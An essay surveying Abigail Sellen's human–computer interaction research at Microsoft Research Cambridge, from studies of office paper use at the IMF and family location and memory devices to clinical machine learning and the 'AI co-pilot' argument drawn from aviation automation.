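# Human–computer interaction research at Microsoft Research Cambridge under Abigail Sellen

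## Paper in offices: where the approach came from

Human–computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of computer systems around the people who use them. Abigail Sellen, a cognitive psychologist and human factors engineer, entered the field in the 1980s, when it was new, and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, UK, in June 2004. She led human-centred research there and later directed the whole lab. Her groups have studied family homes, hospitals and offices, and in recent years the effects of generative AI. The Royal Society elected her a Fellow in 2021. According to its profile, *Professor Abigail Sellen FRS*, her best-known work concerns video telepresence, technology that supports human memory, input devices, and the role of digital tools in office work. Much of the approach comes from research she did before joining Microsoft, on why offices kept using paper after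 they bought computers.

### From San Diego to Microsoft

Sellen graduated in psychology at the University of Toronto and went to the University of California, San Diego, for a doctorate under Don Norman, the psychologist who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*. She had very little interest in computers at the time, but people in San Diego used them for everything. The machines were "designed for engineers by engineers", as she told Gretchen Huizinga in the 2024 podcast *Designing AI for people with Abigail Sellen*, and typing the command rm* was enough to delete all of one's files. The psychologists around Norman thought that designers could begin with how people act and what they want, an idea Sellen remembers as radical. Her doctoral research dealt with human error.

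Other psychologists in San Diego, among them David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Jay McClelland, were building neural networks as models of human memory and learning. Their work led to back-propagation, a procedure for training such networks, and Sellen argues that psychologists are therefore directly responsible for the present wave of AI. Still, she remained sceptical about AI for many years. She thought the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that tried to set down specialists' knowledge in explicit form, were going nowhere.

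Her stepfather, John Senders, was a different kind of influence. He helped found human factors engineering, the study of how people operate machines, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and he believed you could model a person mathematically, much like a machine. In a bank, he would ask her how to use queueing theory to estimate the average wait. Sellen went along with this when she was young but later rejected it, especially after she met her husband, the sociologist Richard Harper. A queueing model works once somebody has established what the people in line are there to do. In an office, often nobody has studied this, and Sellen and Harper's joint studies of paper begin with that question.

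Sellen held a postdoctoral post in Toronto, where she worked with the designer Bill Buxton and others on an early video telepresence system. She then spent seven years at EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, and six at Hewlett-Packard's in Bristol, according to Microsoft Research's *Abigail Sellen*. At Microsoft the group around her changed its name several times. Socio-Digital Systems brought together psychology, sociology, computer science and hardware engineering; Experientia's *Socio-Digital Systems, a Microsoft research project* describes it as one of three groups in a larger research area, Computer-Mediated Living. By 2014 Computer-Mediated Living was the name of a group. Sellen, Banks and colleagues wrote in *The Computer-mediated Living Group, Microsoft Research Cambridge* that its aims included new technologies and "different ways of looking at human behavior". When the Association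 for Computing Machinery interviewed her (2017), Sellen was managing a group named Human Experience & Design and was the lab's deputy director.

Sellen was director by 2024, and Aditya Nori had succeeded her by January 2026. Microsoft Research's page *Aditya Nori* lists his earlier work in machine learning, programming languages and AI for medicine. Sellen remains at the lab as a vice president and distinguished scientist.

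The lab's stated purpose has changed along with its leadership. As director, Sellen said on a Microsoft Research page that the mission was to transform the world through deep research, and added that "we need to put the people at the centre of what we do". Nori at first kept the words about deep research and dropped the sentence about people, though the lab's page from earlier in 2026 still had a focus area on "human agency, creativity and skill". On the December 2026 page, Nori gives the mission as to "invent the scientific foundations of the next generation of intelligence", and the focus areas are hardware, machine learning and research engineering. People, who were once the lab's starting point, now appear at the end of the statement, as the millions whom the technology will empower. Mission statements are weak evidence of what researchers do, however. Sellen is on the December list of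 leaders, and Nori's profile still includes HCI among the fields the lab wants to advance.

### Paper at the International Monetary Fund

Sellen and Harper studied paper in the 1990s at EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory. Xerox had invested heavily in the paperless office, the idea that organisations would soon create, send and store their documents electronically, and many people at the laboratory believed in it. But Xerox also made a good deal of its money from paper, as Sellen and Harper (1997) acknowledged in *Paper as an Analytic Resource for the Design of New Technologies*.

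Sellen and Harper proposed to treat the survival of paper in offices as evidence about the work, though a common explanation was that office workers were set in their ways. People might keep printing things out because the software had a flaw that its makers could soon fix, or because screens and input devices needed years of redesign before they could match what paper did. Paper might also be the best tool for a particular job, in which case designers should plan for it to stay.

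They took this idea to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington, which lends to member countries in balance of payments crises. The IMF had some 3,000 staff, 900 of them economists. It was well equipped for the time, with laptops and docking stations for the economists, one network for the whole staff, and electronic templates for the standard documents, so a shortage of computers cannot explain what the researchers saw. Much of the work centred on "missions", in which a team of about five economists and one or two support staff visited a country for some two weeks and prepared an analysis of its economy, which went to the IMF's Executive Board as a staff report.

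The research had two parts. The first was ethnography, the close observation of people in their own setting. It consisted of six months of fieldwork, the observation of a mission, and interviews with 138 staff. The second was a diary study over five days in May 1995 with 25 of those staff: seven administrators, two research assistants, eleven economists and five chiefs or deputy chiefs. Each morning they listed what they planned to do, and during the day they logged what they did. In the evening a researcher went through the log with them and asked which documents and tools they had used, and whether these were on paper or on screen.

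The economists used paper in nearly all their editing and reviewing, which took up 71 percent of their authoring time, against 29 percent for drafting. They mostly edited their own sections on the computer, but 89 percent of the time they did so with paper documents at hand, usually other sections of the same report or reports from earlier years. They always marked up other people's documents on paper, occasionally with an electronic file open as well. Meetings took up 44 percent of all editing and reviewing. This joint work centred on paper for 82 percent of the time and combined paper with on-line tools for the rest.

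Office workers used paper for practical reasons. An economist could lay last year's report beside the keyboard and compare it with the draft on a small screen without one window covering another. Reviewers could write comments in the margin, where they were easy to tell from the text, and leave the author to decide whether to make the changes. In meetings, people could see whether a colleague was turning towards the document, leafing ahead or putting it aside, which helped keep everyone discussing the same page.

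The percentages come from a small sample in an unusual office. Only eight of the 16 economists and chiefs in the diary study gave complete data, because the others were too busy or away. IMF reports combine the professional judgements of several authors, who must agree on one interpretation, and Sellen and Harper expected paper to matter less for joint writing where the analysis was easier. The account of why people used paper is better supported than the percentages, because it also draws on the six months of fieldwork and the interviews.

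### Handing over a document

Sellen and Harper described what paper did in terms of affordances, the actions that an object's properties make possible for a person. Gaver (1991) had already recommended the concept for analysing technologies from the user's side. Paper is thin and light, so people can spread it out or carry it down a corridor. It is also a single object in a single place, which mattered at the IMF when one department delivered a document to another.

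IMF staff had to send finished drafts of their reports to the Policy Development and Review department (PDR) for criticism. The IMF had automatic routing for this, but staff sometimes preferred to deliver a printed copy by hand. They did not do so often and considered it fairly important when they did. Sellen and Harper found four reasons for these visits. The author could explain what was unusual about the report and ask how long the review would take. The visit also showed respect; one deputy chief thought the delivery of papers to PDR "too important to leave to email". It eased relations with a department whose job was to find fault. Finally, the printed copy on the reviewer's desk showed that the report had arrived and served as a reminder to read it.

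An e-mail attachment moves the text faster than a person can, but it does not do the other things that hand delivery does. A digital replacement would have to give the sender and recipient an occasion to talk, let the sender mark the document as important, confirm that it had arrived and keep it in the recipient's view, but it would not have to look like paper. Sellen and Harper considered handing over a floppy disk, which would preserve the visit but not the chance to go through the pages together. The handheld computers of the day were too small for two people to read from together. They saw more promise in video links with a shared view of the document, although most commercial systems then made people choose between seeing the document and seeing each other.

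Sellen later told the ACM that a document left on a colleague's chair means "read this", and that everyone else in the room can see it there. Few people would mention this if a software designer asked what they needed from a document, which is a good reason to watch people work before designing for them.

### Reading on paper and on screen

The IMF economists printed out long documents whenever they had to understand them in order to write something else. Existing experiments on reading did little to explain this, since most measured speed, proofreading accuracy or comprehension in artificial tasks and found small or inconsistent differences between paper and screen. In *A Comparison of Reading Paper and On-Line Documents* (1997), O'Hara and Sellen therefore set up a task closer to the economists' work. Ten volunteers from their own laboratory's research and administrative staff each summarised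 a four-page article from a science magazine in 200 to 300 words. Five read and wrote on paper, and five in Microsoft Word on a Macintosh. The researchers filmed them, then played back clips and asked what they had been doing and why.

Four of the five paper readers made quick notes during their first pass through the article, without interrupting their reading. They used line thickness to show importance and asterisks to link distant passages. Four of the five screen readers said they would have marked up the article had it been on paper, but only one tried, by customising the toolbar so that he could draw boxes around the text. The others disliked altering the original. Paper readers also used both hands to move through the article, keeping their place with one while searching with the other, and sometimes lifted a page before they had finished it. They remembered where on a page they had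 seen a fact. Scrolling was slow, and the text did not move until the reader let go of the scroll bar. All five paper readers unclipped the article and laid its pages out around them. None of the screen readers could see even one whole page at a legible size.

O'Hara and Sellen concluded that for reading in order to write, "the benefits of paper far outweigh those of on-line tools". This is a strong conclusion to draw from ten colleagues without quantitative analysis. They did not report whether the paper group wrote better summaries, so the benefits were to the process, as readers described it. The groups also differed in both how they read and how they wrote, and some of the trouble on screen came from switching between the article and the summary in overlapping windows. The researchers chose ordinary equipment over the best available, and said that better systems might change the result.

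Two years later Sellen helped show that one of these faults lay in the interface. *Supporting Memory for Spatial Location while Reading from Small Displays* (O'Hara, Sellen and Bentley, 1999) reported an experiment in which a carefully designed display restored readers' memory for where information was, which ordinary scrolling undermines. The point about layout has lasted longer. The Connected Learning Alliance (2014) discussed a school study of tenth-graders who read either on paper or as PDFs, and suggested that the paper readers' advantage might come from spreading out their pages while they answered questions. The PDF readers had to switch between the text and the quiz on a single screen. If so, a second screen might remove much of the difference.

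### What happened to office paper

Sellen and Harper brought this research together in *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, a 2001 book that won an award from the engineering society IEEE. They reported that an organisation's paper consumption rises by 40 percent on average when it adopts e-mail. National consumption of common office paper also rose, by 14.7 percent between 1995 and 2000, according to Conversable Economist's *The paperless office headed that way at last* (2012), so computers seemed to be making offices use more paper.

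The trend reversed almost as soon as the book was published. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates how much office-type paper, such as copier paper and stationery, the country throws away or recycles. Its figures in *Nondurable Goods* include paper from homes and schools but exclude other kinds of paper that offices use.

| Year | Office-type paper, United States (million tons) |
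|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.00 |
| 1990 | 6.41 |
| 2000 | 7.42 |
| 2005 | 6.62 |
| 2010 | 5.26 |
| 2015 | 4.53 |
| 2018 | 3.97 |

The amount fell by 46 percent between 2000 and 2018, to slightly below its 1980 level. Broader categories of paper have kept shrinking since then. US shipments of all printing and writing paper fell by 8 percent in 2025, according to PaperAge. Allianz Trade attributes the long decline of such paper partly to reduced office printing.

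The title was therefore wrong as a forecast. The economist John Quiggin noticed this early. In *The myth of "The Myth of the Paperless Office"*, signed John Q (2007), he called the book a fairly sophisticated analysis that explained how offices could use much less paper, and complained that only the title had stuck. Sellen has since described its contents similarly, telling the ACM that the book did not call the paperless office a bad idea. She and Harper had argued that abolishing paper as an end in itself would not necessarily make an office work better. The 1997 study had also predicted a mix of paper and electronic documents well into the future, and four million tons a year is consistent with that.

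The reason paper use fell matters more for assessing the method than the fall itself. Computers may have acquired the affordances they had lacked. The 1997 papers called for larger or multiple displays, pens that write on the screen, and comments that stay separate from the text, all of which are now ordinary. The workers may also have changed. In 2005 a paper-industry consultant told The Christian Science Monitor, for *What ever happened to the paperless office?*, that paper use per worker was finally falling because more people were comfortable with information that existed only in electronic form. Plumer, in *Going Paperless*, reported a similar explanation from *The Economist*: younger workers, who had grown up with e-mail, felt less need to print. Sellen and Harper had conceded in 1997 that they had "not yet begun to consider" generational differences. Both explanations are probably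 partly true, and the amount of paper used can't show which is right. The second, though, points to a weakness in the method. Researchers who watched people at work in 1995 could learn what those people needed from a document, but some of those needs may have been habits that the next generation would not share.

Sellen drew a more limited lesson when she applied the book to AI in 2024. She told Huizinga that before anyone puts AI into a workflow or replaces part of one, they need to understand how people do the work now, what the workers get out of it and what value they bring. The new system does not have to work the same way as the old one, she said, but "it's got to do the same job". Her examples were air traffic control, where removing the controllers' paper flight strips led to what she called disasters, and hospitals that tried to do away with paper records. Hospital records did eventually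 go digital, after what she described as "a lot of chaos on the path".

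## Studies of family life and memory at the Cambridge lab

Sellen and Harper had studied tools that people already used in offices. The Cambridge group also built prototypes and ran field trials, in which people used the prototypes at home or at work. It is harder to say in advance what a device should do for a family than for an economist writing a report. One of the group's household prototypes proved valuable for a reason its designers had not expected.

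### The Whereabouts Clock

The Whereabouts Clock was a household display that showed where each member of a family was. It was a touch-screen tablet in a case like a mantelpiece clock's, with regions for home, work and school in place of the hours, and an unlabelled region for everywhere else. Brown, Taylor and colleagues (2007) described a trial with families in *Locating Family Values* and acknowledged that the Weasley family has a similar clock in the Harry Potter books. Sellen was the fourth of the paper's six authors. She was the first author of *The Whereabouts Clock* (2006), about an earlier office test, and of *Supporting family awareness with the Whereabouts Clock* (2009), a book chapter about the family trial.

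Each participant carried a smartphone running the group's software, usually in addition to their own phone. At home, work or school, they picked the matching label from a menu, and the phone stored the identities of nearby mobile masts. It then kept scanning for masts and compared them with the stored places to find the best match. When the phone detected a move from one zone to another, it sent a text message to the Clock, which moved that person's icon and chimed. Family members could also text the Clock, which announced their messages with a cuckoo sound.

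The Clock used only four categories for each person's location, although the phones could have supplied more detail. The designers chose broad categories because exact positions might intrude on people's privacy and because families seldom need them. Knowing that somebody has left work is enough to plan a meal. The designers also made the Clock readable only inside the house, so that only people allowed into the home could consult it.

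Five families from the Cambridge area, 26 people in all, tried the Clock over a total of six months. Each family had it for at least a month, and two enthusiastic families kept it for two. Researchers interviewed them about once a week. Participants sometimes forgot the extra phone or let its battery run down, so the phones tracked them on an average of 72 percent of trial days. Each person sent the Clock an average of 1.6 messages a week.

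The researchers expected the Clock to help with planning, and to some extent it did. One father saw that his wife was on her way home early and had dinner ready when she walked in. Another household spoke of "put-the-kettle-on" movements. A mistake meant, at worst, boiling the kettle unnecessarily. But families mentioned reassurance most, and much of the time the Clock was useful because it confirmed what they already expected. A mother whose daughter had gone away to university felt calmer when the Clock showed that she had arrived. The father in the same family liked to see everyone's icons "nestling" together at home in the evening, although some of his children were in other houses.

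Families could do a lot with two bits of information because they knew each other's routines. One mother had registered the stretch of river where she rowed as "school". When her icon appeared there briefly after work, her family understood that she was cycling home over the bridge. A retired father switched his label from home to work when he sat down at his computer, a few metres from the Clock, and back again when he watched television. Brown and colleagues concluded that designers should give up the "smart home" that does a family's work for it and build technologies that "let people be smart". This is an early example of what the group's writing on AI calls augmentation, which means designing technology to extend what people can do instead of replacing them.

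### Privacy in the family trial

The researchers repeatedly asked the families whether they were concerned about surveillance, since the Clock showed parents where their teenagers were. None reported any concern, and the questions puzzled them because the Clock displayed things they already told each other. They objected only when the researchers suggested far more open designs, such as showing their locations to everybody on the internet. One teenager's friends had said that the parents were checking up, but the teenager disagreed because the Clock was "not accurate enough" and it was still possible to go places without the parents knowing.

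This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers interviewed each family with as many members present as possible, so teenagers may well have answered questions about parental tracking in front of their parents. The families had also agreed in advance to let the researchers see their locations and messages, which would have put off anyone with strong feelings about privacy. Brown and colleagues conceded that the families they studied might be atypical.

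Some of their other findings suggest that the Clock put a little pressure on people. Participants who were late, or somewhere unexpected, felt they should text an explanation. Brown and colleagues wrote that location had a moral side in these families, with right and wrong places to be. When a phone was near the edge of a zone, its owner's icon fluttered between two places, which worried the people at home. Having to account for one's movements is a large part of what people dislike about surveillance, though nobody called any of this a loss of privacy.

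The researchers came to suspect that their privacy measures had been an over-reaction, and they planned more flexible labels and a phone version. But the teenager's remark suggests that the families may have been relaxed because the Clock gave only vague locations. Only a trial with more exact locations could have settled this, so the findings do not show that families would accept satellite tracking of their children.

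### SenseCam: remembering and knowing

SenseCam, which Lyndsay Williams invented at the Cambridge lab, is a camera worn around the neck that takes a picture automatically when its sensors detect a change in light or infrared radiation, or after 90 seconds without one. It was part of a wider interest in lifelogging, the automatic recording of as much of a person's daily life as possible. Lifelogging's advocates usually said that it would support memory. In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) noted that there was little systematic evidence for this, and they ran an experiment to gather some.

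Sellen and her colleagues distinguished remembering an event from knowing that it happened. People who remember a lunch can picture themselves back at the table. People who only know about it infer that it happened, perhaps because they always eat with the same friends on Tuesdays. A photograph can produce either. Knowing is enough to find a lost object or recall a name, but not to relive a day.

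Nineteen undergraduates wore the camera for two days, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. It took an average of 643 pictures a day. The researchers also asked the students to take at least 40 a day themselves, by pressing a button, to compare deliberate pictures with automatic ones. They tested the students' memory after about three days and again after about ten days. Ten of the students came back after four months.

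In each test the students had two minutes to write down what they had done in one half of a particular day, marking each event "remember", "know" or "guess". They then put ten of their pictures in order and had another two minutes to add to the list. They did the same for days when they had not worn the camera, using another student's pictures. This let the researchers separate the effect of seeing one's own day from the effect of looking at any pictures and thinking for longer.

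The students remembered more additional events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing another student's. Their own pictures also helped them to know what had happened, and helped as much after four months as after three days, while the help from another student's pictures declined. They could put their own pictures in order better than chance, but not another student's, so they must have drawn on knowledge of their own lives and not just on clues such as daylight. They recognised their own pictures more than 80 percent of the time.

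Sellen and colleagues suggested that such pictures may gradually lose their power to bring back an experience while still helping people work out what they did. The contrast is plausible but not firmly established. The decline in remembering fell just short of statistical significance (p < .07), and the main analysis covers only the ten students who took all three tests. At four months the researchers had to reuse pictures these students had already seen, which may have helped them know what the pictures showed. The researchers also could not check whether the events the students listed had really happened.

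Wearing the camera also made a day more memorable. Students remembered more about their camera days even before they saw any pictures, and some recalled people's comments on the device. Sellen and colleagues called this a flaw and recommended that people in future studies wear the camera on the comparison days too.

Harper and others took a different approach to SenseCam in *Thanks for the Memory* (2007). They reported that the pictures did not match users' own memories of their days, but that users were still delighted with them. Users made evocative stories out of ordinary activities that they would not normally have recounted. If that is why people enjoy such a camera, a memory test will miss much of its value.

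### The dispute over recording everything

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer and the best-known advocate of lifelogging, also worked at Microsoft. He recorded many aspects of his own life, and in *Total Recall* (2009) he and Jim Gemmell described a future in which people would capture everything they read, wrote, said and saw. Bell had kept huge stacks of old papers, which he eventually digitised. Xconomy's *Microsoft's Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate* (2010) quotes his reason for keeping them, that he would someday "need to refind at least one old item". On that reasoning he had to keep everything, since he could not know beforehand which item he would need.

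Sellen and the psychologist Steve Whittaker answered this view in "Beyond Total Capture" (2010). They asked what a lifelog was supposed to help with, and listed five things:

- recollecting, or thinking back to an experience in detail, for instance to find a lost object;
- reminiscing, which means reliving the past for pleasure or sentiment;
- retrieving a particular document or record;
- reflecting on patterns in one's life;
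- remembering intentions, such as taking medicine or keeping an appointment.

They found little evidence that lifelogging systems helped with any of these. People seldom looked at the digital mementos they already had. When researchers asked families to choose objects at home that held memories for them, fewer than 2 percent of the choices were digital. Lifelogging systems also took little account of how memory works. They tended to arrange material by date, but a place, a face or a name usually brings back more than a date, as Xconomy noted. They also concentrated on the past, although most people have more trouble remembering what they intend to do.

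Low use does not refute Bell, however, because he wanted an archive as a kind of insurance, which can be worth having even if it is rarely used. Whether it is worthwhile then depends on the effort it requires. Sellen and Whittaker argued that a huge archive takes effort to maintain and search, and that total capture is impossible because each kind of data needs its own sensor and somebody has to choose among them. The argument about effort weakens as storage and search improve. Their argument about memory, that a photograph of a lunch may remind somebody of the experience but does not contain it, does not depend on how much effort an archive takes.

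Sellen's own experiment does not fit well with her and Whittaker's advice to be selective. She and her colleagues had predicted that pictures people chose to take would be the better reminders, but people remembered more events when shown the automatic ones. Software had picked the test pictures for their colours, clarity and faces, so nobody had to go through all 643. This favours recording widely and selecting afterwards, which is closer to Bell's position. Sellen and Whittaker also overstated the experiment when they wrote that the pictures' power to prompt recollection fell rapidly after only three months. The late test came at four months, and the fall was not statistically significant.

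The group's later work on memory dealt with what people would want to keep and leave to their children. *The Future of Looking Back* (2019), a Microsoft Research page, describes a project in which Richard Banks, Sellen and Siân Lindley explored digital heirlooms. One was a viewer that would store a dead relative's online photographs, so the family could take it off a shelf like an album without having to run the account. Another, the Backup Box, would sit in the living room and copy its owner's Twitter messages in case the service disappeared. The page calls the box an insurance policy, which is Bell's argument on a smaller scale.

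### *Being Human* and the turn to values

In March 2007 Microsoft brought researchers and company representatives together near Seville to discuss what HCI should become by 2020. The resulting report, *Being Human*, came out in April 2008 with 45 contributors. Harper and Sellen edited it with two university researchers, Tom Rodden and Yvonne Rogers. HCI had focused on usability, or how easy a system is to learn and use. Harper, Rodden and colleagues (2008) argued that usability was no longer enough once computers had spread into most of life, and that designers should begin by asking which human values a technology would serve or damage.

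They proposed adding a stage called "understand" before the usual design cycle, in which researchers study people, design something, build it and evaluate it. In the new stage, researchers would decide which values, and whose, they care about, and think through the conflicts between them with help from philosophers and other outsiders.

They illustrated the difference this could make with mobile television. Usability research had dealt with picture quality and programme guides on small screens. A team that included Harper looked at why people wanted video on their phones, and found that they used clips socially, for instance to torment a friend with the goal that beat his side. The team built a system for saving television clips and sending them by Bluetooth. The transfers worked, but users thought they had failed, because the receiving phone filed each clip in a documents folder, as a computer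 would, and went back to its idle screen. Phones with the rival Symbian system put the file in the inbox, like a message. Users wanted to feel that somebody had handed them something. The system also made it easy to copy programmes without paying and to spread offensive material, so the designers had supported one value while putting others at risk.

The report also uses the Whereabouts Clock as an example, but it gives weaker support for the proposed first stage, conceptual analysis. Thinking about values beforehand led the team to limit what the Clock revealed, but it also led them to expect a planning tool. They discovered the importance of reassurance only when families lived with the device, so the case is better evidence for field trials.

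A panel at the 2021 CHI conference, a large HCI meeting, revisited the report. The panel's abstract, *HCI 2020* (2021), lists four questions: how well the forum and report had identified trends and shaped the field; what they had missed; how valuable they had been to the field, the participants and the sponsors; and what this implied for a similar vision of 2035. It does not give the panellists' answers.

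The pages on "increasingly clever computers" have aged well, though Harper and colleagues had no experiments on the questions they raised there in 2008. They asked which tasks were suitable for computers and when humans should be in charge. They called a sense of control over one's environment a key human value, and asked whether clever machines would strengthen or undermine it. Teachers feared that children were losing mental arithmetic to the calculator, and Harper and colleagues wondered which skills might be lost next.

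## From machine learning in the clinic to the AI co-pilot

A few years after *Being Human*, the Cambridge lab had to work out how doctors and a machine should share a task. Assess MS was a system for rating how well people with multiple sclerosis (MS) can move. MS is an inflammatory disease of the central nervous system that can cause tremor, weakness and numbness, and its course is hard to predict. The system used Microsoft's Kinect, a video-game camera that records the distance to each point in the picture. The lab's HCI and machine-learning groups developed it with the drug company Novartis and hospitals in Basel, Bern and Amsterdam, according to Microsoft Research's *Assessing Multiple Sclerosis with Kinect*.

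### Assess MS

Neurologists track MS with the Expanded Disability Status Scale, which runs from 0 (normal) to 10 (death from the disease). The patient does exercises, such as stretching out an arm then touching the nose, and the neurologist scores each one, often from 0 to 4. Doctors may disagree about whether the same movement is a 1 or a 2, and one doctor may rate it differently on another day, according to Microsoft's *From gaming system to medical breakthrough*. Because scores vary, drug trials need many patients to show whether a treatment works, so Novartis wanted a more consistent measure. Sellen told Microsoft's writer that the aim was to "bolster the expert" with data that doctors could weigh along with everything else they knew.

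The researchers began by watching neurologists, and found that the examination was much less standard than the scale suggests. *Usability and Acceptability of ASSESS MS* (Morrison, D'Souza and colleagues, 2015), with Sellen as last author, describes what they saw. Some neurologists started the finger-nose test with the patient's arm out to the side, others with it in front. They gave weaker patients easier exercises. They often stood in front of patients to demonstrate a movement, touched them to show which side to use, or stayed close for safety. These differences don't trouble a neurologist, but a machine-learning system compares each recording with those of earlier patients, so it may mistake a different instruction for a different degree of illness. A doctor standing in front of the camera also spoils the recording.

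The team redesigned the device so that staff would help the camera without having to think about it. They put the controls on a small tablet behind the camera, where the person running the examination would naturally stand. A larger screen showed the patient a simple animation of each movement. Staff could skip or repeat a movement and started each recording themselves, so they had time to talk to the patient.

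After an hour's training, six neurologists and six nurses then examined 51 patients at the three hospitals. Patients performed 97.6 percent of the movements as instructed, and nobody blocked the camera. However, the researchers scored only seated movements and left out each professional's first two examinations as practice. More than a third of the recordings were made at the wrong distance. The study tested whether staff could make good recordings, not whether the algorithm rated them correctly.

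Nurses did as well as neurologists with the system but felt differently about it. One neurologist missed touching the patient, another disliked having a third party in the room, and in earlier testing a doctor had complained that the job was now "something that my assistant could do". The nurses had no such complaints and welcomed the on-screen guidance. The researchers had wanted nurses to be able to run the system because that would be cheaper. The phrase "bolster the expert" somewhat obscures the fact that the system let nurses do more while taking over part of the neurologists' work.

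### Explaining the score to a doctor

Doctors need some way to judge a score that a machine gives them. In *Visualizing Ubiquitously Sensed Measures of Motor Ability in Multiple Sclerosis* (2018), Morrison, Huckvale and six colleagues, including Sellen, tried to show how the algorithm reached its score. The algorithm sampled random blocks of the video, each covering a small area for part of the movement, and estimated how often the motion inside each block changed direction. It then used a series of branching rules to turn these estimates into a score from 0 to 4. The researchers laid a heat map over a picture of a patient to show which blocks mattered most.

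The map helped the team check that the algorithm was not relying on irrelevant details such as the patient's height. But it baffled five clinicians working on the project, even after several explanations. Doctors look at the body itself, but many of the blocks lay beside it, where an unsteady patient would sway and a healthy person would not. One clinician asked whether the height of a box showed the size of the tremor. In a later version, some blocks only helped the algorithm work out which arm the patient was using. Morrison and colleagues concluded that exposing the algorithm's steps does not help doctors, because people and algorithms reach decisions in different ways. They suggested showing context instead, such as the quality of the recording and how the patient compared with others.

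Sellen said in a seminar at Lancaster University that the neurologists preferred to have the original video, with the other displays as aids, according to Goldsworthy, who was in the audience and describes the talk in *Symbiotic Design*. This is probably because a doctor can judge the movement from the video and then decide how much weight to give the score. But when the team interviewed nine neurologists about three possible displays, the neurologists felt no need to see the patient's body, since it added nothing to the examination. They preferred a single image in which the movement appeared as a wave and a tremor as spikes. Perhaps video matters most to a doctor who wants to check a score and was not in the room. By 2018 nobody had used Assess MS to predict scores in consultations, so the doctors were all giving opinions about a tool they had yet to use with patients.

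In the same talk, Sellen listed four things that users must understand about such a system:

- what it senses, as when the screen behind the camera shows staff what the camera can see;
- what it perceives, meaning how it finds shapes in the data (a shiny chair upset the depth camera, though other clutter did not);
- what it recognises, meaning how it labels those shapes (one of Microsoft's photo apps suggested "hermit crab" for a crumpled piece of paper);
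- how it acts, meaning the rules by which it responds.

She added that a system does not always have to be right as long as users can understand why it was wrong. That is reasonable for a photo app. In a clinic, the doctor also has to notice the mistake, and the confusion over the heat maps suggests that this can be difficult.

### Voice assistants

Early voice assistants gave users little of this understanding. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Ewa Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users between November 2014 and February 2015, ten of whom used Apple's Siri. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. Nearly all had begun by playing with it, and its jokes led them to expect more intelligence than it had. Most gave up on a task after the assistant failed at it a few times, but kept using it for things like weather reports and reminders. They checked anything complicated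 on the screen. People with less technical knowledge tended to blame themselves for the failures. Users of Google Now, which seemed to have less personality, treated it as a way to search by voice and had more accurate expectations.

The sample was small, mostly male and mostly British, and today's language models handle requests that those assistants could not. People learn to check the work of an assistant that often fails, but they have less reason to check one that writes fluently and is usually right. This became Sellen's next concern. She told Huizinga that when deep learning took off, she never saw where it was heading, and that what the systems can do still amazes her.

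### Four lessons from aviation

Sellen wrote *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) with Eric Horvitz, a colleague at Microsoft in Redmond, and *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version in 2024. It is an opinion article and reports no new experiments. In their account, a co-pilot works under human direction, converses fluently, has some agency and its own skills, and can serve as a backup. Most importantly, the human is the pilot, who makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility. They draw their warnings from human factors engineering, especially Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks.

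Automation tends to leave people monitoring machines, which they do badly. Sellen and Horvitz cite a study by Mackworth (1950), in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. They also cite research by Warm and colleagues that linked such work to stress. When autopilots were new, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor the pilots instead.

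If the automation fails, the person has to take over without having followed what was happening. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot of their Boeing 747 during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. Sellen and Horvitz also cite studies of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who use it can become complacent and respond more slowly to hazards.

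Pilots who leave the flying to an autopilot may also lose the skills they need in an emergency, including the ability to work out what has gone wrong. As evidence, Sellen and Horvitz cite the airlines' practice of putting pilots in simulators and injecting faults. They cite no measurements of how much skill pilots lose, and they say that very little is known about how handing work to AI will affect people's thinking. The lab later studied that question in experiments on generative AI.

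The last lesson is about misplaced trust. Early accident analyses found that pilots either accepted the autopilot's output blindly or did nothing until it alerted them, a tendency now called automation bias. Sellen and Horvitz write that people are known to do the same with AI, but the experiments they cite, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found no automation bias. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's.

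Their other example, the 1977 Tenerife disaster, does not fit the co-pilot metaphor well. In this accident, the deadliest in aviation history, the KLM captain was in charge and was wrong, and investigators partly blamed the junior crew's reluctance to challenge him. A co-pilot that only obeyed would not have helped, so an AI co-pilot must be able to object even if the human has the final say.

Aviation is also an unusually careful industry. Pilots have extensive training, checklists and a human colleague beside them. Someone who uses AI to write a report usually has none of these, so the same problems could be more common in offices, though mistakes there will usually matter less.

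### Agency, augmentation and well-being

Sellen and Horvitz advise designers to keep people involved throughout a task, and to consider having the AI check the person's work, as a spell checker does. A system should make clear what it can do and how confident it is. New users should see examples of both correct and incorrect output, and developers should look in usage data for signs that people accept too much of the output. The published version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* adds that people may decide differently depending on whether they see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment.

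Their case for human agency is mainly about responsibility. People often take the blame when a badly designed system fails, so whoever is held responsible for a result should have control over it. Sellen and Horvitz want users to direct the work and to choose when and how they take part. They also warn that this is hard to design, and that developers may settle for simpler ways of adding AI to their software.

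Sellen also compares this relationship to the one between Bertie Wooster and his butler Jeeves in P. G. Wodehouse's stories. She told Huizinga that Jeeves foresees that Wooster will wake with a hangover and has a tonic ready, but also knows which decisions to leave to Wooster and when to get out of the way. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Jeeves is much cleverer than Wooster and usually gets his way, often without Wooster noticing.

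To augment people's skills, Sellen and Horvitz recommend designing AI as a coach, so that people keep what they have learned when they work without it. In support, they cite educators who are trying out chatbots as tutors. These trials show that people find the idea promising, but not that students retain the skills.

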